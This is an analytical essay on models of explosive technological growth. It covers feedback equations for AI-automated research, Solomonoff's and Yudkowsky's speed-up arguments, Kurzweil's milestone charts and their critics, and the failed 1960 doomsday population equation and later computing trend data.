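S is research effort, which could mean the number of researchers, the hours they work or the money spent on them. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding effort at a given moment. If λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ = 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate the same team can achieve, and if β = 0, ideas never get harder to find.

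With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find at all, growth slows, and only a growing research force can keep it exponential. When it does, A grows λ/β times as fast as S. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses λ/β as its main measure of the returns to research. If research effort grew by 4% a year and the technology improved by 6%, the ratio would be 1.5.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that S rises in proportion to A. Twice as good a technology then supplies twice the research effort, and S^λ becomes a multiple of A^λ. Adding the exponents gives

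p = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is explosive only if λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, p is 1.2, and A becomes infinite after 50 years if c is the same as before. If β is 0.8 instead, p is 0.8 and A reaches 32 in that time. AI does all the research in both examples, so full automation is not enough for an explosion. Full automation raises p by λ, which may be too small to offset the rising difficulty of ideas.

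The assumption that S rises in proportion to A is also strong. It is most plausible when A stands for the efficiency of AI software, because halving the computation a program needs lets twice as many copies run on the same chips. But research may also need experiments, data or human judgement, and better software doesn't make any of these more plentiful. If these bottlenecks made S rise only as the square root of A, λ would have to be more than twice β for growth to become explosive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites both diminishing returns and bottlenecks in rejecting Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts that both could slow growth, but argues from evidence it calls preliminary and sometimes mixed that the feedback may be strong enough to overcome them.

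*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, the industry can be self-amplifying even though none of them would be on its own. Each organisation gains from the others' discoveries as well as its own, so a test of one organisation's internal feedback could miss explosive growth across the industry.

### Researchers who run on their own computers

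In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) calculated what might happen once machines could do computer science. He noted that the price of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many machine researchers as human ones, the price would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more machine researchers, who would cut the price even faster.

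Let N be the size of the research community (1 at the start), x the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff's assumptions are

dN/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = aN

where a is (ln 2)/4, the value that gives a doubling every four years when N = 1. Together they give

dN/dt = a(N² − 1)/2 + R.

Once N is large, the N² term dominates, which is the case p = 2. The model then reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. If R = 1, which at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year, this takes about four and a half years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and about 21 and a half with a hundredth. Spending less delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, because Solomonoff assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

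Yudkowsky (1996), in the mailing-list post *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, used faster researchers instead of more of them. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years of the researchers' own working time. When machine researchers first match human ones, a doubling takes two calendar years. They then move to the new chips, which run them twice as fast, and do the next two years' work in one. The doublings take

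2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p is again 2. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously instead of after each full doubling, chip speed would become infinite even sooner, after 2.9 years.

Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that improving a mind might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that computers of this kind would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. But the reply assumes that one task, designing faster chips, never gets harder. If each doubling needs more thinking than the last, the series changes:

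- At 1.5 times as much thinking, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years and so on, and the total is 8 years.
- At twice as much, every doubling takes 2 years, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- At three times as much, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and growth slows.

The λ and β condition applies here too. Doubling the researchers' speed doubles their output, so λ = 1. If chip design needs twice as much thinking for each successive doubling, then β = 1.

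Hanson (1996), in a reply under the same title, objected that computing power is not the same as being smart and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computing power doubles every two subjective years. Kitchen (1996), also replying under that title, thought speed alone would be enough if the machines started at human level, but he supported the second objection. Chip designers already used computers to simulate and lay out their circuits, and there were many more designers than a few decades earlier. The two-year doublings had therefore needed a growing amount of effective work, as one would expect if β were above zero. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to shorten the doubling time but leave it roughly constant.

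Twelve years later, Yudkowsky argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that the tools, at least, had made little difference. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would cut an 18-month doubling time to perhaps 17 months. But if the engineers themselves ran on chips, chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast. The comparison is a useful test of whether a loop is strong, but Yudkowsky made his guess about Intel without having worked there. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate the latest research chips on ten-year-old hardware. Even if Yudkowsky was right about tools, that would not answer Kitchen's point about the growing number of designers.

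By then, Yudkowsky used the speed-up only as an illustration. He said it was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it left out the more interesting question of what smarter minds, rather than faster ones, could do.

### A step that cannot be shortened

The four-year sum holds only if every part of the work speeds up with the researchers' thinking. Suppose instead that each new generation of chips also needs a fixed three months of manufacturing.

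| Doubling | Time it takes without the delay | Total without the delay | Time it takes with the delay | Total with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 27 months | 27 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 months | 15 months | 42 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 9 months | 51 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 4.5 months | 61.5 months |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 48 months | 3 months | 78 months |
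| 20th | 2 minutes | 48 months | 3 months | 108 months |

The thinking time still adds up to four years, but manufacturing adds three months for every doubling, so the total time no longer has a limit. Growth settles down to one doubling every three months, which would make computers 16 times as powerful every year. After nine years they would be about a million times as powerful as at the start, but growth would be exponential, with no date at which it became infinite. A delay of one day would also prevent growth from becoming infinite, although it would then settle at one doubling a day.

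Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, generalizes this point. He calls the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Even very rapidly growing improvements are not enough if the generation time is fixed, but if it shrinks to zero quickly enough, each cycle needs to add only a fixed amount. In an example from Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, each machine takes two years of its own time to design one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each generation therefore takes half as much calendar time as the last, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years, and even these modest gains would raise intelligence beyond every limit.

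Growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed delay. The table assumes one doubling per cycle, but better researchers might get more out of each cycle. If four successive three-month cycles brought one, two, four and eight doublings, the technology would improve by a factor of 32,768 in a year. This is double exponential growth, which Ord argues people have neglected. His result helps Kurzweil's case because, with a fixed delay, double exponential growth no longer depends on feedback within a narrow range.

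Delays can also make a process look much less explosive than it is. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes the first artificial nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If all of them had come out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The corresponding danger for AI would be a self-improvement loop that now has to wait for new chips but could later speed up by avoiding that wait. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that improves itself by rewriting its own software or getting more computers over a network, without needing a new chip factory. Software has delays too, since a new model needs training and testing, but they are shorter.

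Whether faster researchers can shorten a delay depends on its cause. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines that chip progress stalls for ten years until someone makes a difficult breakthrough. Researchers who thought 64 times as fast would do those ten years of work in about eight weeks. This holds if the delay comes from a lack of ideas, and if their instruments and robots are as fast as their thinking, which he assumes. If they had to wait for a chemical reaction or a slow-growing crystal, thinking faster would not shorten the wait.

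### How many models predict an explosion?

Sandberg's survey covers thirteen types of singularity model, and five of them can reach infinity at a finite date.

| Type of model | Feedback | What makes it explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Population and technology | More people find more ideas, which allow a larger population | Technology grows with population multiplied by technology |
| Economic growth through research | Knowledge and capital produce more of both | Their exponents in research add up to more than 1 |
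| Vinge and Moravec | Computers produce the knowledge that improves computers | Computer performance rises steeply enough with knowledge |
| Solomonoff | Cheaper computing buys more machine researchers | Progress is proportional to the number of researchers |
| Growth of cities | Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person | Output rises faster than population, and resources do not run out |

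The other eight types vary widely. An input-output model of the economy gives exponential growth, and Kurzweil's model gives double exponential growth. In Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers, output doubles in months but never becomes infinite. In Rein Taagepera's population model, growth is explosive at first and then stops being explosive, for example because resources run out. In another type, growth levels off because there is only so much to discover. In another, machines improve at a constant rate and overtake people. The last two types describe new levels of organisation and limits to prediction, and neither gives a growth curve for technology.

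Sandberg concludes that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. In the economic models, the feedback can come from several factors combined. Suppose the research equation has an exponent of 0.6 for existing knowledge and 0.5 for capital. Neither would make growth explosive alone, but capital also grows as technology improves, so together they act like a p of 1.1.

Five out of thirteen is not the probability of an explosion, because researchers choose their equations partly by the results they consider reasonable. Sandberg cites the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who ruled out any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or started from nothing at a definite date in the past. Of the three cases of p, only p = 1 passes both tests. Sandberg objects that an abstract model does not have to hold for all time, so a curve that would eventually become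 infinite could still describe the next few decades well. He also sees the opposite bias in people who already believe in a singularity, who are more likely to fit curves that contain one.

He also found hardly any models of Good's idea, in which smarter minds design still smarter ones. Most of the equations model people, machines, money or speed instead. Yudkowsky doubts that a single law of growth could cover the subject, because different kinds of investment in thinking have given such different returns. In the worst case he describes, a machine that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 in natural logarithms, and reinvesting it raises the total only to 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing, so growth stops at a ceiling, which is worse than any positive p would predict.

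### How far growth goes before the equation fails

Solomonoff did not take the infinity in his equation literally. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as one approaches it. He thought that "infinity is a bit high", but expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before his equation failed. Sandberg compares such models to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but work very well away from them. A contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies to Vinge, says that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity finite, and that something, such as breakdowns or power failures, always supplies one.

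The size of the resistance matters a great deal. Suppose the p = 1.5 example has a ceiling, K, and growth slows in proportion to how much of it the technology has already used, so that dA/dt = 0.1·A^1.5·(1 − A/K). If K is 1,000, A reaches about 700 in year 20, when the original equation reaches infinity. If K is 5, A is only 4.2 in year 20, almost the same as in the p = 0.5 example, where growth slowed from the start. A forecaster who knows only that p is above 1 therefore can't tell whether to expect a transformed world or a modest improvement.

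Some limits are extremely distant. Sandberg gives a physical bound of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram, one-metre system can hold, while a one-terabyte drive holds about 10^13. Closing that gap would take about a hundred doublings, or 200 years at one doubling every two years and 25 years at one every three months. Chalmers thinks that human brains are probably far from the limits of what physics allows, so a process that stopped far short of infinity could still far exceed human intelligence. But the equation for p also leaves out nearer limits, such as shortages of electricity or money.

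## Does the history of life and civilisation show steady acceleration?

Kurzweil's claim that technology continues biological evolution rests on a list of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, that come closer and closer together. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plots them on charts where the points fall near a straight line, which he treats as evidence that evolution has been accelerating for billions of years. The line is good evidence only if the people who chose the milestones were as thorough about the distant past as about their own century.

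### The milestone charts

The best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots events including the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion (when most of the main groups of animals appeared), the first primates, upright walking, spoken language, farming, writing, printing, the telephone and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten.

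The points run down towards the present in a nearly straight line. The gap before the next event shrinks from hundreds of millions of years for an event a billion years ago to a few decades for an event a century ago. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Kurzweil extends his law beyond this period, back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the universe.

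The chart fits Kurzweil's law less well than it seems. A straight line with this slope means that the gap after each event is a fixed share of the event's age. If the share is one half, an event 800 years ago is followed by others 400, 200 and 100 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before the present. This is hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at the date of the chart. If the time for a paradigm shift halved every decade, as he claims, gaps would have been 1,024 times longer a century ago than now, and the points would curve steeply upward with age on these axes.

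Kevin Drum, an American political blogger, extended the line to the present and asked what it meant. In a 2005 reply published by the Washington Monthly, Kurzweil said that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past, and that nobody should extend the line because a logarithmic time axis can't go into the future. He said that projecting the trend requires an ordinary time axis, which he had used to chart how many years telephones, television and other inventions took to reach mass use. He is right about the axis, but points that form a straight line on one of these charts can't also form a straight line on the other, so the milestones would not support the exponential trend he wants to project.

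### How a list can produce the line

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised a more basic objection in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that a chart of this kind will always put the singularity at "just about now", whenever someone draws it. In the version reprinted in Veneer Magazine, he points out that Kurzweil's line stops about thirty years before the present, and that when Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening already. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to the choice of events. People know more about recent history and divide it more finely, so their lists get denser towards the present even if change is not speeding up.

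For example, suppose one important thing has happened every year for the past eight years, so the true rate is constant. Someone asked to name the main events picks those from one, two, four and eight years ago. The gaps between them are then four years, two years and one year, and each gap is half the age of the event that starts it. On Kurzweil's axes, these points lie on a straight line.

Kelly overstates when he blames only the axes. A complete list of the same eight events would have a gap of one year at every age, which would give a flat line on the same chart. The line slopes only when the person making the list omits more of the past than of the present, and the logarithmic scale then makes this selection look like a law of nature.

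The table below tries the objection on a list that a well-read person could have made in 1900, ending with Marconi's radio in 1895.

| Event | Years until the next event | Gap as a share of the event's age in 1900 | Gap as a share of the event's age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press (about 1450) | 319 | 71% | 55% |
| Watt's steam engine (1769) | 61 | 47% | 24% |
| Passenger railway between cities (1830) | 46 | 66% | 23% |
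| Telephone (1876) | 19 | 79% | 13% |

If ages are measured from 1900, each gap is between about half and four-fifths of the event's age, with no trend, so the points scatter around a straight line that leads to 1900. If ages are measured from 2026, the gaps are a smaller and smaller share of the age, and the line bends. A modern list-maker would have to add events from the twentieth century to straighten it. Four hand-picked inventions can't prove that Kurzweil's list is biased, but they show that someone in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart and concluded that the great change was about to arrive.

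In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that he does not predict an infinity, and compared his Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. Neither point addresses the choice of events.

Kurzweil answers that problem with a second chart, which combines fifteen lists of key events from other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These points also fall along a straight line. We wouldn't expect fifteen other lists to show the same pattern if Kurzweil had picked events to suit his theory, so the chart is a fair answer to a charge of personal bias.

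Combining lists does not answer Kelly and Myers, because it removes only the errors that differ from one list to another. If one author dates the first use of fire too early and another dates it too late, the average will be closer to the truth. But averaging can't correct the result if all fifteen lists leave out most of the remote past. The list-makers all lived at about the same time and knew far more about the last three centuries than about any three centuries of the Stone Age. For the history of life, the evidence itself also favours recent periods, since older rocks have had longer to erode and usually preserve fewer fossils. A better test would compare lists from different centuries, to see whether events always cluster just before the list-maker's own time.

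The objection means that the chart can't be used to measure acceleration, but it doesn't show that the pace of change has been constant. Stone hand-axes kept much the same form for hundreds of thousands of years, while the telephone went from Bell's first model to the smartphone in less than 150 years. These examples are enough to show that technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but not whether the pace rose smoothly or is still rising.

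### Modis and Huebner

In 2005, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked five members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. One of them, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, had worked on the same subject about ten years earlier. He accepts that milestones have come faster and faster, but thinks the total amount of change may be following an S-curve.

An S-curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential before its midpoint. Suppose that total change will eventually reach 100 and that half of it has happened by now. Four units of time ago, the S-curve stood at 1.80, and an exponential with the same beginning stood at 1.83. Two units ago, they stood at 11.9 and 13.5. The difference is obvious only now, with the S-curve at 50 and the exponential at 100. From this point on, the S-curve's rate of change falls.

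Modis therefore looks at what each curve implies for recent years. He says the exponential would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century, and he wrote well before 2025 that such events were already overdue. On the S-curve, change is near its fastest, and the generation born after the Second World War will have seen more change in a lifetime than anyone before or after.

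The prediction for 2025 clearly failed if a milestone has to be comparable with the telephone or nuclear power. Even someone who counted every important AI system of that year would struggle to fill a century's list. This failure is evidence against the exponential, but it gives much less support to the S-curve. Modis fits his curve to milestones that people chose, so if recency bias caused the rise in the data, the S-curve describes the same bias. A list also tends to thin out in its last few years because nobody yet knows which recent inventions will matter, and this could look like the top of an S-curve.

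Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same journal in 2005. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure, innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. American patents per person peaked in 1915. Huebner thought technology might be approaching an economic limit, beyond which inventions would be possible but not worth their cost.

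Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and could not measure innovation. This complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to his own milestones. The futurist John Smart argued that much recent innovation happens inside machines, where historians don't notice it. A new phone may contain hundreds of improvements in chip design, materials and software, but a historian will probably record only the phone. If Smart is right, the count misses more innovation every year.

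Even if Huebner's count is accurate, it doesn't show that technology as a whole has slowed. World population grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per person could have fallen by three-quarters while the world's total still rose. An inventor in one country can use an idea from any other, so the total is the better guide to how fast technology advances. The figure per person is more useful for judging whether each new idea takes more people to find than the last.

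### A curve fitted to people

A forecaster can avoid the problem of choosing milestones by using a countable quantity. Henry Adams, the American historian, tried this in the first decade of the twentieth century. As Fisher and Severini recount, he started from the doubling rate of coal production, proposed a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. But a quantity that doubles at regular intervals never reaches infinity, so he could not have derived that date from his coal figures.

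*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, used a better quantity, human population, and a more suitable equation. The date in the title is when population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

They began with a population in which births exceed deaths at a constant rate a per member. A population of size N then grows exponentially, with dN/dt = aN. In a limited environment, crowding usually lowers a, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population then follows an S-curve, as biologists had seen with fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

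Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that can't cooperate compete with one another. People can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people could then make life safer and more productive, and a would rise with N. They tried the simple form a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. This gives

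dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), and therefore N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the date, K combines the other constants and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They called t₀ "doomsday".

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after leaving out those that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit was:

- t₀ = 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way
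- K = 1.79 × 10^11, with an error of 0.14 × 10^11
- k = 0.990, with an error of 0.009

Because k is so close to 1, the feedback exponent p is about 2, so the population's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. Each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The decimal in 2026.87 falls on about 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The exact day is a joke, since the error is five and a half years, but the mathematics was serious. The paper claims that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 a forecaster could predict it to within about ten years.

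Von Foerster and colleagues' analysis has an advantage over the milestone charts because they calculated its end date from the data. Kurzweil measures time back from the present, so his line has to end there. Von Foerster and colleagues also used logarithmic axes, but they counted time back from a date that was then 66 years in the future.

They also ran the curve backwards, partly for fun. It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The equation therefore cannot hold for all of the past, however well it fits two thousand years of it.

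The paper mocked both sides of the argument about overpopulation. Pessimists feared famine, but the paper argued that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and, on this curve, would continue to do so. "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death," it said. "They will be squeezed to death." It proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family.

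SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Its authors defended it in print. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually without questioning it.

### When and why the curve failed

The table compares the 1960 equation with United Nations estimates of world population. The last two columns give the average annual growth over the previous ten years.

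| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For thirty years, the world had more people than the doomsday equation predicted. In October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science*. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports his finding that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. A month before the predicted doomsday, the equation gave about two trillion people. DeGeurin's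 *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the actual number at around 8.3 billion.

Writers disagree about when the world's population departed from the curve. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) dates the departure from 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds it evident from the late 1970s, and SciTechDaily gives 1993. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they compare growth or total population. Actual growth stopped rising around 1970, while the growth predicted by the curve kept rising and overtook it during the 1970s. Because the population had started above the curve, it did not fall below the predicted number until the 1990s, about twenty years later.

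Birth rates fell first in richer countries and then in most others. Von Foerster and colleagues had treated the population growth rate as a rough sign of the standard of living, so better cooperation would improve lives and also speed up growth. That was a reasonable assumption for most of history, because people with more food raised more surviving children. In the twentieth century, people with more money increasingly chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the cut that the "peoplo-stat" was meant to bring about has happened, mostly without the taxes and laws proposed at the time.

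The curve would have failed soon afterwards anyway. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that critics said the model ignored practical limits on how quickly people can multiply. By 2007, the curve required the population to double in ten years, and by 2020 in three and a half, which is faster than people can have children and raise them. But the slowdown began when the population was still taking more than thirty years to double, so the feedback from wealth to births failed long before biology would have stopped it.

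The error of 5.5 years measured only how well the old estimates fixed the date if the equation continued to hold. It did not allow for a change in how many children people wanted. Birchenall similarly argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic period, when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

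Later data also make the two thousand years look less like a single curve. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic and reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. He found such a line from about 1700 to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve. If that curve had continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today, and the population would not become infinite until 3130. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

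Extrapolation remains risky even when the curve bends instead of going to infinity. Yakovenko then forecast that world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and decline to 5.82 billion by 2062. This already looks doubtful, since DeGeurin's figure for 2026 is above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (2026), the UN's 2024 projection has population rising to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s before slowly declining.

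The doomsday equation fitted well for two thousand years but did not hold for another thirty, so a long record of good fit is not enough reason to trust a curve. Its failure doesn't mean that every accelerating trend must end soon, though. It failed because birth rates fell, which has no direct effect on, for example, the price of a computer chip. A sceptic about another trend needs to identify which part of its feedback loop is likely to fail, while anyone who expects the trend to continue needs a reason other than its past fit to think every part will hold.

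### World output and the missing researchers

Economists have found similar acceleration in world output, the total value of goods and services produced. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, argued that population and output had grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, and that both pointed to a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. They took the date to mark an abrupt change to a new kind of growth, not a point of infinite output, and suggested that the change had already begun because population growth had peaked in 1970. Yakovenko objects that singularity dates of 2040 or 2050 can fit the population data up to 2000, but not the data since then.

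The economist David Roodman made a more careful attempt in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted an equation in which growth could be either exponential or faster to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model also includes random shocks, so a plague or a run of good inventions can push output off its path for a long time. It therefore produces a range of possible futures, and in the median case output becomes infinite in 2047.

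Roodman did not take the infinity literally. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than a century of fairly steady growth suggests, and that it could take off or collapse. When he added natural resources that production can use up, his model could produce a boom followed by a crash. Allowing for shocks is a clear improvement on the 1960 method, which treated departures from the curve as simple errors. But the estimates for early periods are very uncertain, and output since about 1970 has grown more slowly than his model would predict from earlier history.

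The essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, offers an explanation for the slowdown. Alexander calls his argument very speculative and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with most of its good ideas. He argues that for most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Each generation was therefore larger and more inventive than the last, and world output doubled in less and less time. In his account, this acceleration ended around 1960 because greater wealth no longer made the population grow faster.

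Machines replaced some of the missing workers but not the missing inventors. As Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". A rich society can send more people to university, but only until most of those who could do research are doing it. AI might restore the feedback loop. If money can buy computers that do research as well as people, more output pays for more research, which raises output further. Hyperbolic growth could then return even if the computers were not much more intelligent than people, at least until some other shortage stopped it.

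On this argument, the old acceleration ended because growing output stopped producing more researchers, not because technology had run out of possible improvements. The failure of the doomsday equation would therefore give limited support to Kurzweil's expectations. For the acceleration to start again, growing output would have to supply more researchers again, but even that would not be enough if ideas became harder to find faster than AI could supply researchers. The old loop ran for thousands of years while many simple inventions were still to be made, and a new one would start from much more advanced technology.

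Alexander's explanation also depends on growth before 1960 having followed a single law. He thinks the Industrial Revolution hardly shows in the record of world output, because doubling times were already falling along the same line. His chart of doubling times shares a weakness with Kurzweil's, since it uses a logarithmic scale of years before 2020, which makes a curve aimed at 2020 look straight. Yakovenko's population curves, by contrast, change abruptly around 1700. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the take-off in world output to about 1700, although his method is rough. He looks for the level of output above which the figures best fit a particular statistical distribution.

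If there was a break in 1700, the long record looks more like several periods with different causes, including the large-scale use of coal, than one accelerating process. AI could still begin another such period. The speed of growth would then depend on what AI can do and how quickly people can build more of it, and early population figures, such as those for the Roman Empire, would be little help in predicting either.

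## Has computing followed the curve Kurzweil drew?

Computing allows a better test of Kurzweil's law than population or a list of milestones, because the number of calculations a dollar buys is measurable and his 2001 essay gives a formula for it in any year. The formula predicts that this number will keep growing and that its doubling time will keep shrinking. The number has kept growing, but its latest measured doubling time is about twice as long as the formula predicts.

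### A century of records

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the strongest independent evidence for shrinking doubling times. It uses a historical database with two series, performance and performance per dollar, for each of three tasks, which are storing information, sending it and calculating with it. The storage data run from punch cards to optical discs, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

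Each series contains only record-breaking machines, so the researchers did not need to know about every ordinary one. But a stall produces no new records, so it appears only as a gap at the end of the data.

Nagy and colleagues fitted each series with the equation

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is the date, and α and β are constants. The shape of the curve depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. A positive λ gives slower growth, and a negative λ gives hyperbolic growth. This is the feedback equation in another form, because it implies dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ), so the feedback exponent p is 1 − λ. The model also allows for a run of good machines that keeps a series above its trend for years, which might otherwise look like a change in the trend itself.

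In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so the plain exponential could be rejected. Kurzweil had claimed much the same about calculation. Nagy and colleagues confirmed this with a stricter test and extended it to storage and communication.

The test gave less support to Kurzweil's own curve, the double exponential. Nagy and colleagues compared it with the hyperbola and with two plain exponentials joined at a break, whose date they fitted to the data. They scored each curve for fit, with a penalty for extra constants. The hyperbola scored worse than the two-piece exponential in five of the six series and better than the double exponential in four. But the scores were so close that they declined to say which curve was best.

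The choice matters because a two-piece exponential speeds up only once. Suppose price-performance doubled every three years until 1945 and every eighteen months after that. The doubling time would have shrunk over the whole century but stayed constant since 1945. The economist William Nordhaus had reported a major break in computing speeds around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues distrust such explanations because anyone who allows one break has no reason to rule out more.

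They were just as cautious about the future, warning that a curve that fits the past may not predict what comes next. A hyperbola has to stop fitting the data before it reaches infinity, and their estimates of when it would get there were too uncertain to be useful. They also mentioned a nearer limit, the cost of a chip factory, which was doubling every three years.

### Technologies that left the trend

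In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Rieber and a co-author found several exceptions in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Of the five measures they looked at, only computations per dollar was still growing exponentially.

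Clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, stopped growing exponentially in 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat. A chart in *The Singularity Is Near* had used an industry forecast to project years of further growth. The capacity per chip of DRAM, a computer's main memory, had quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. The price of SRAM, the small, fast memory built into processors, fell sharply during the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

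Hard drives followed an exponential curve for about thirty years. In October 2011, floods in Thailand damaged several factories, and the price of storage rose. The price was still fairly flat when Rieber and her co-author wrote. The floods are a counterexample to Kurzweil's claim that wars and recessions do not disturb these trends, although one accident is weak evidence about the long-run rate.

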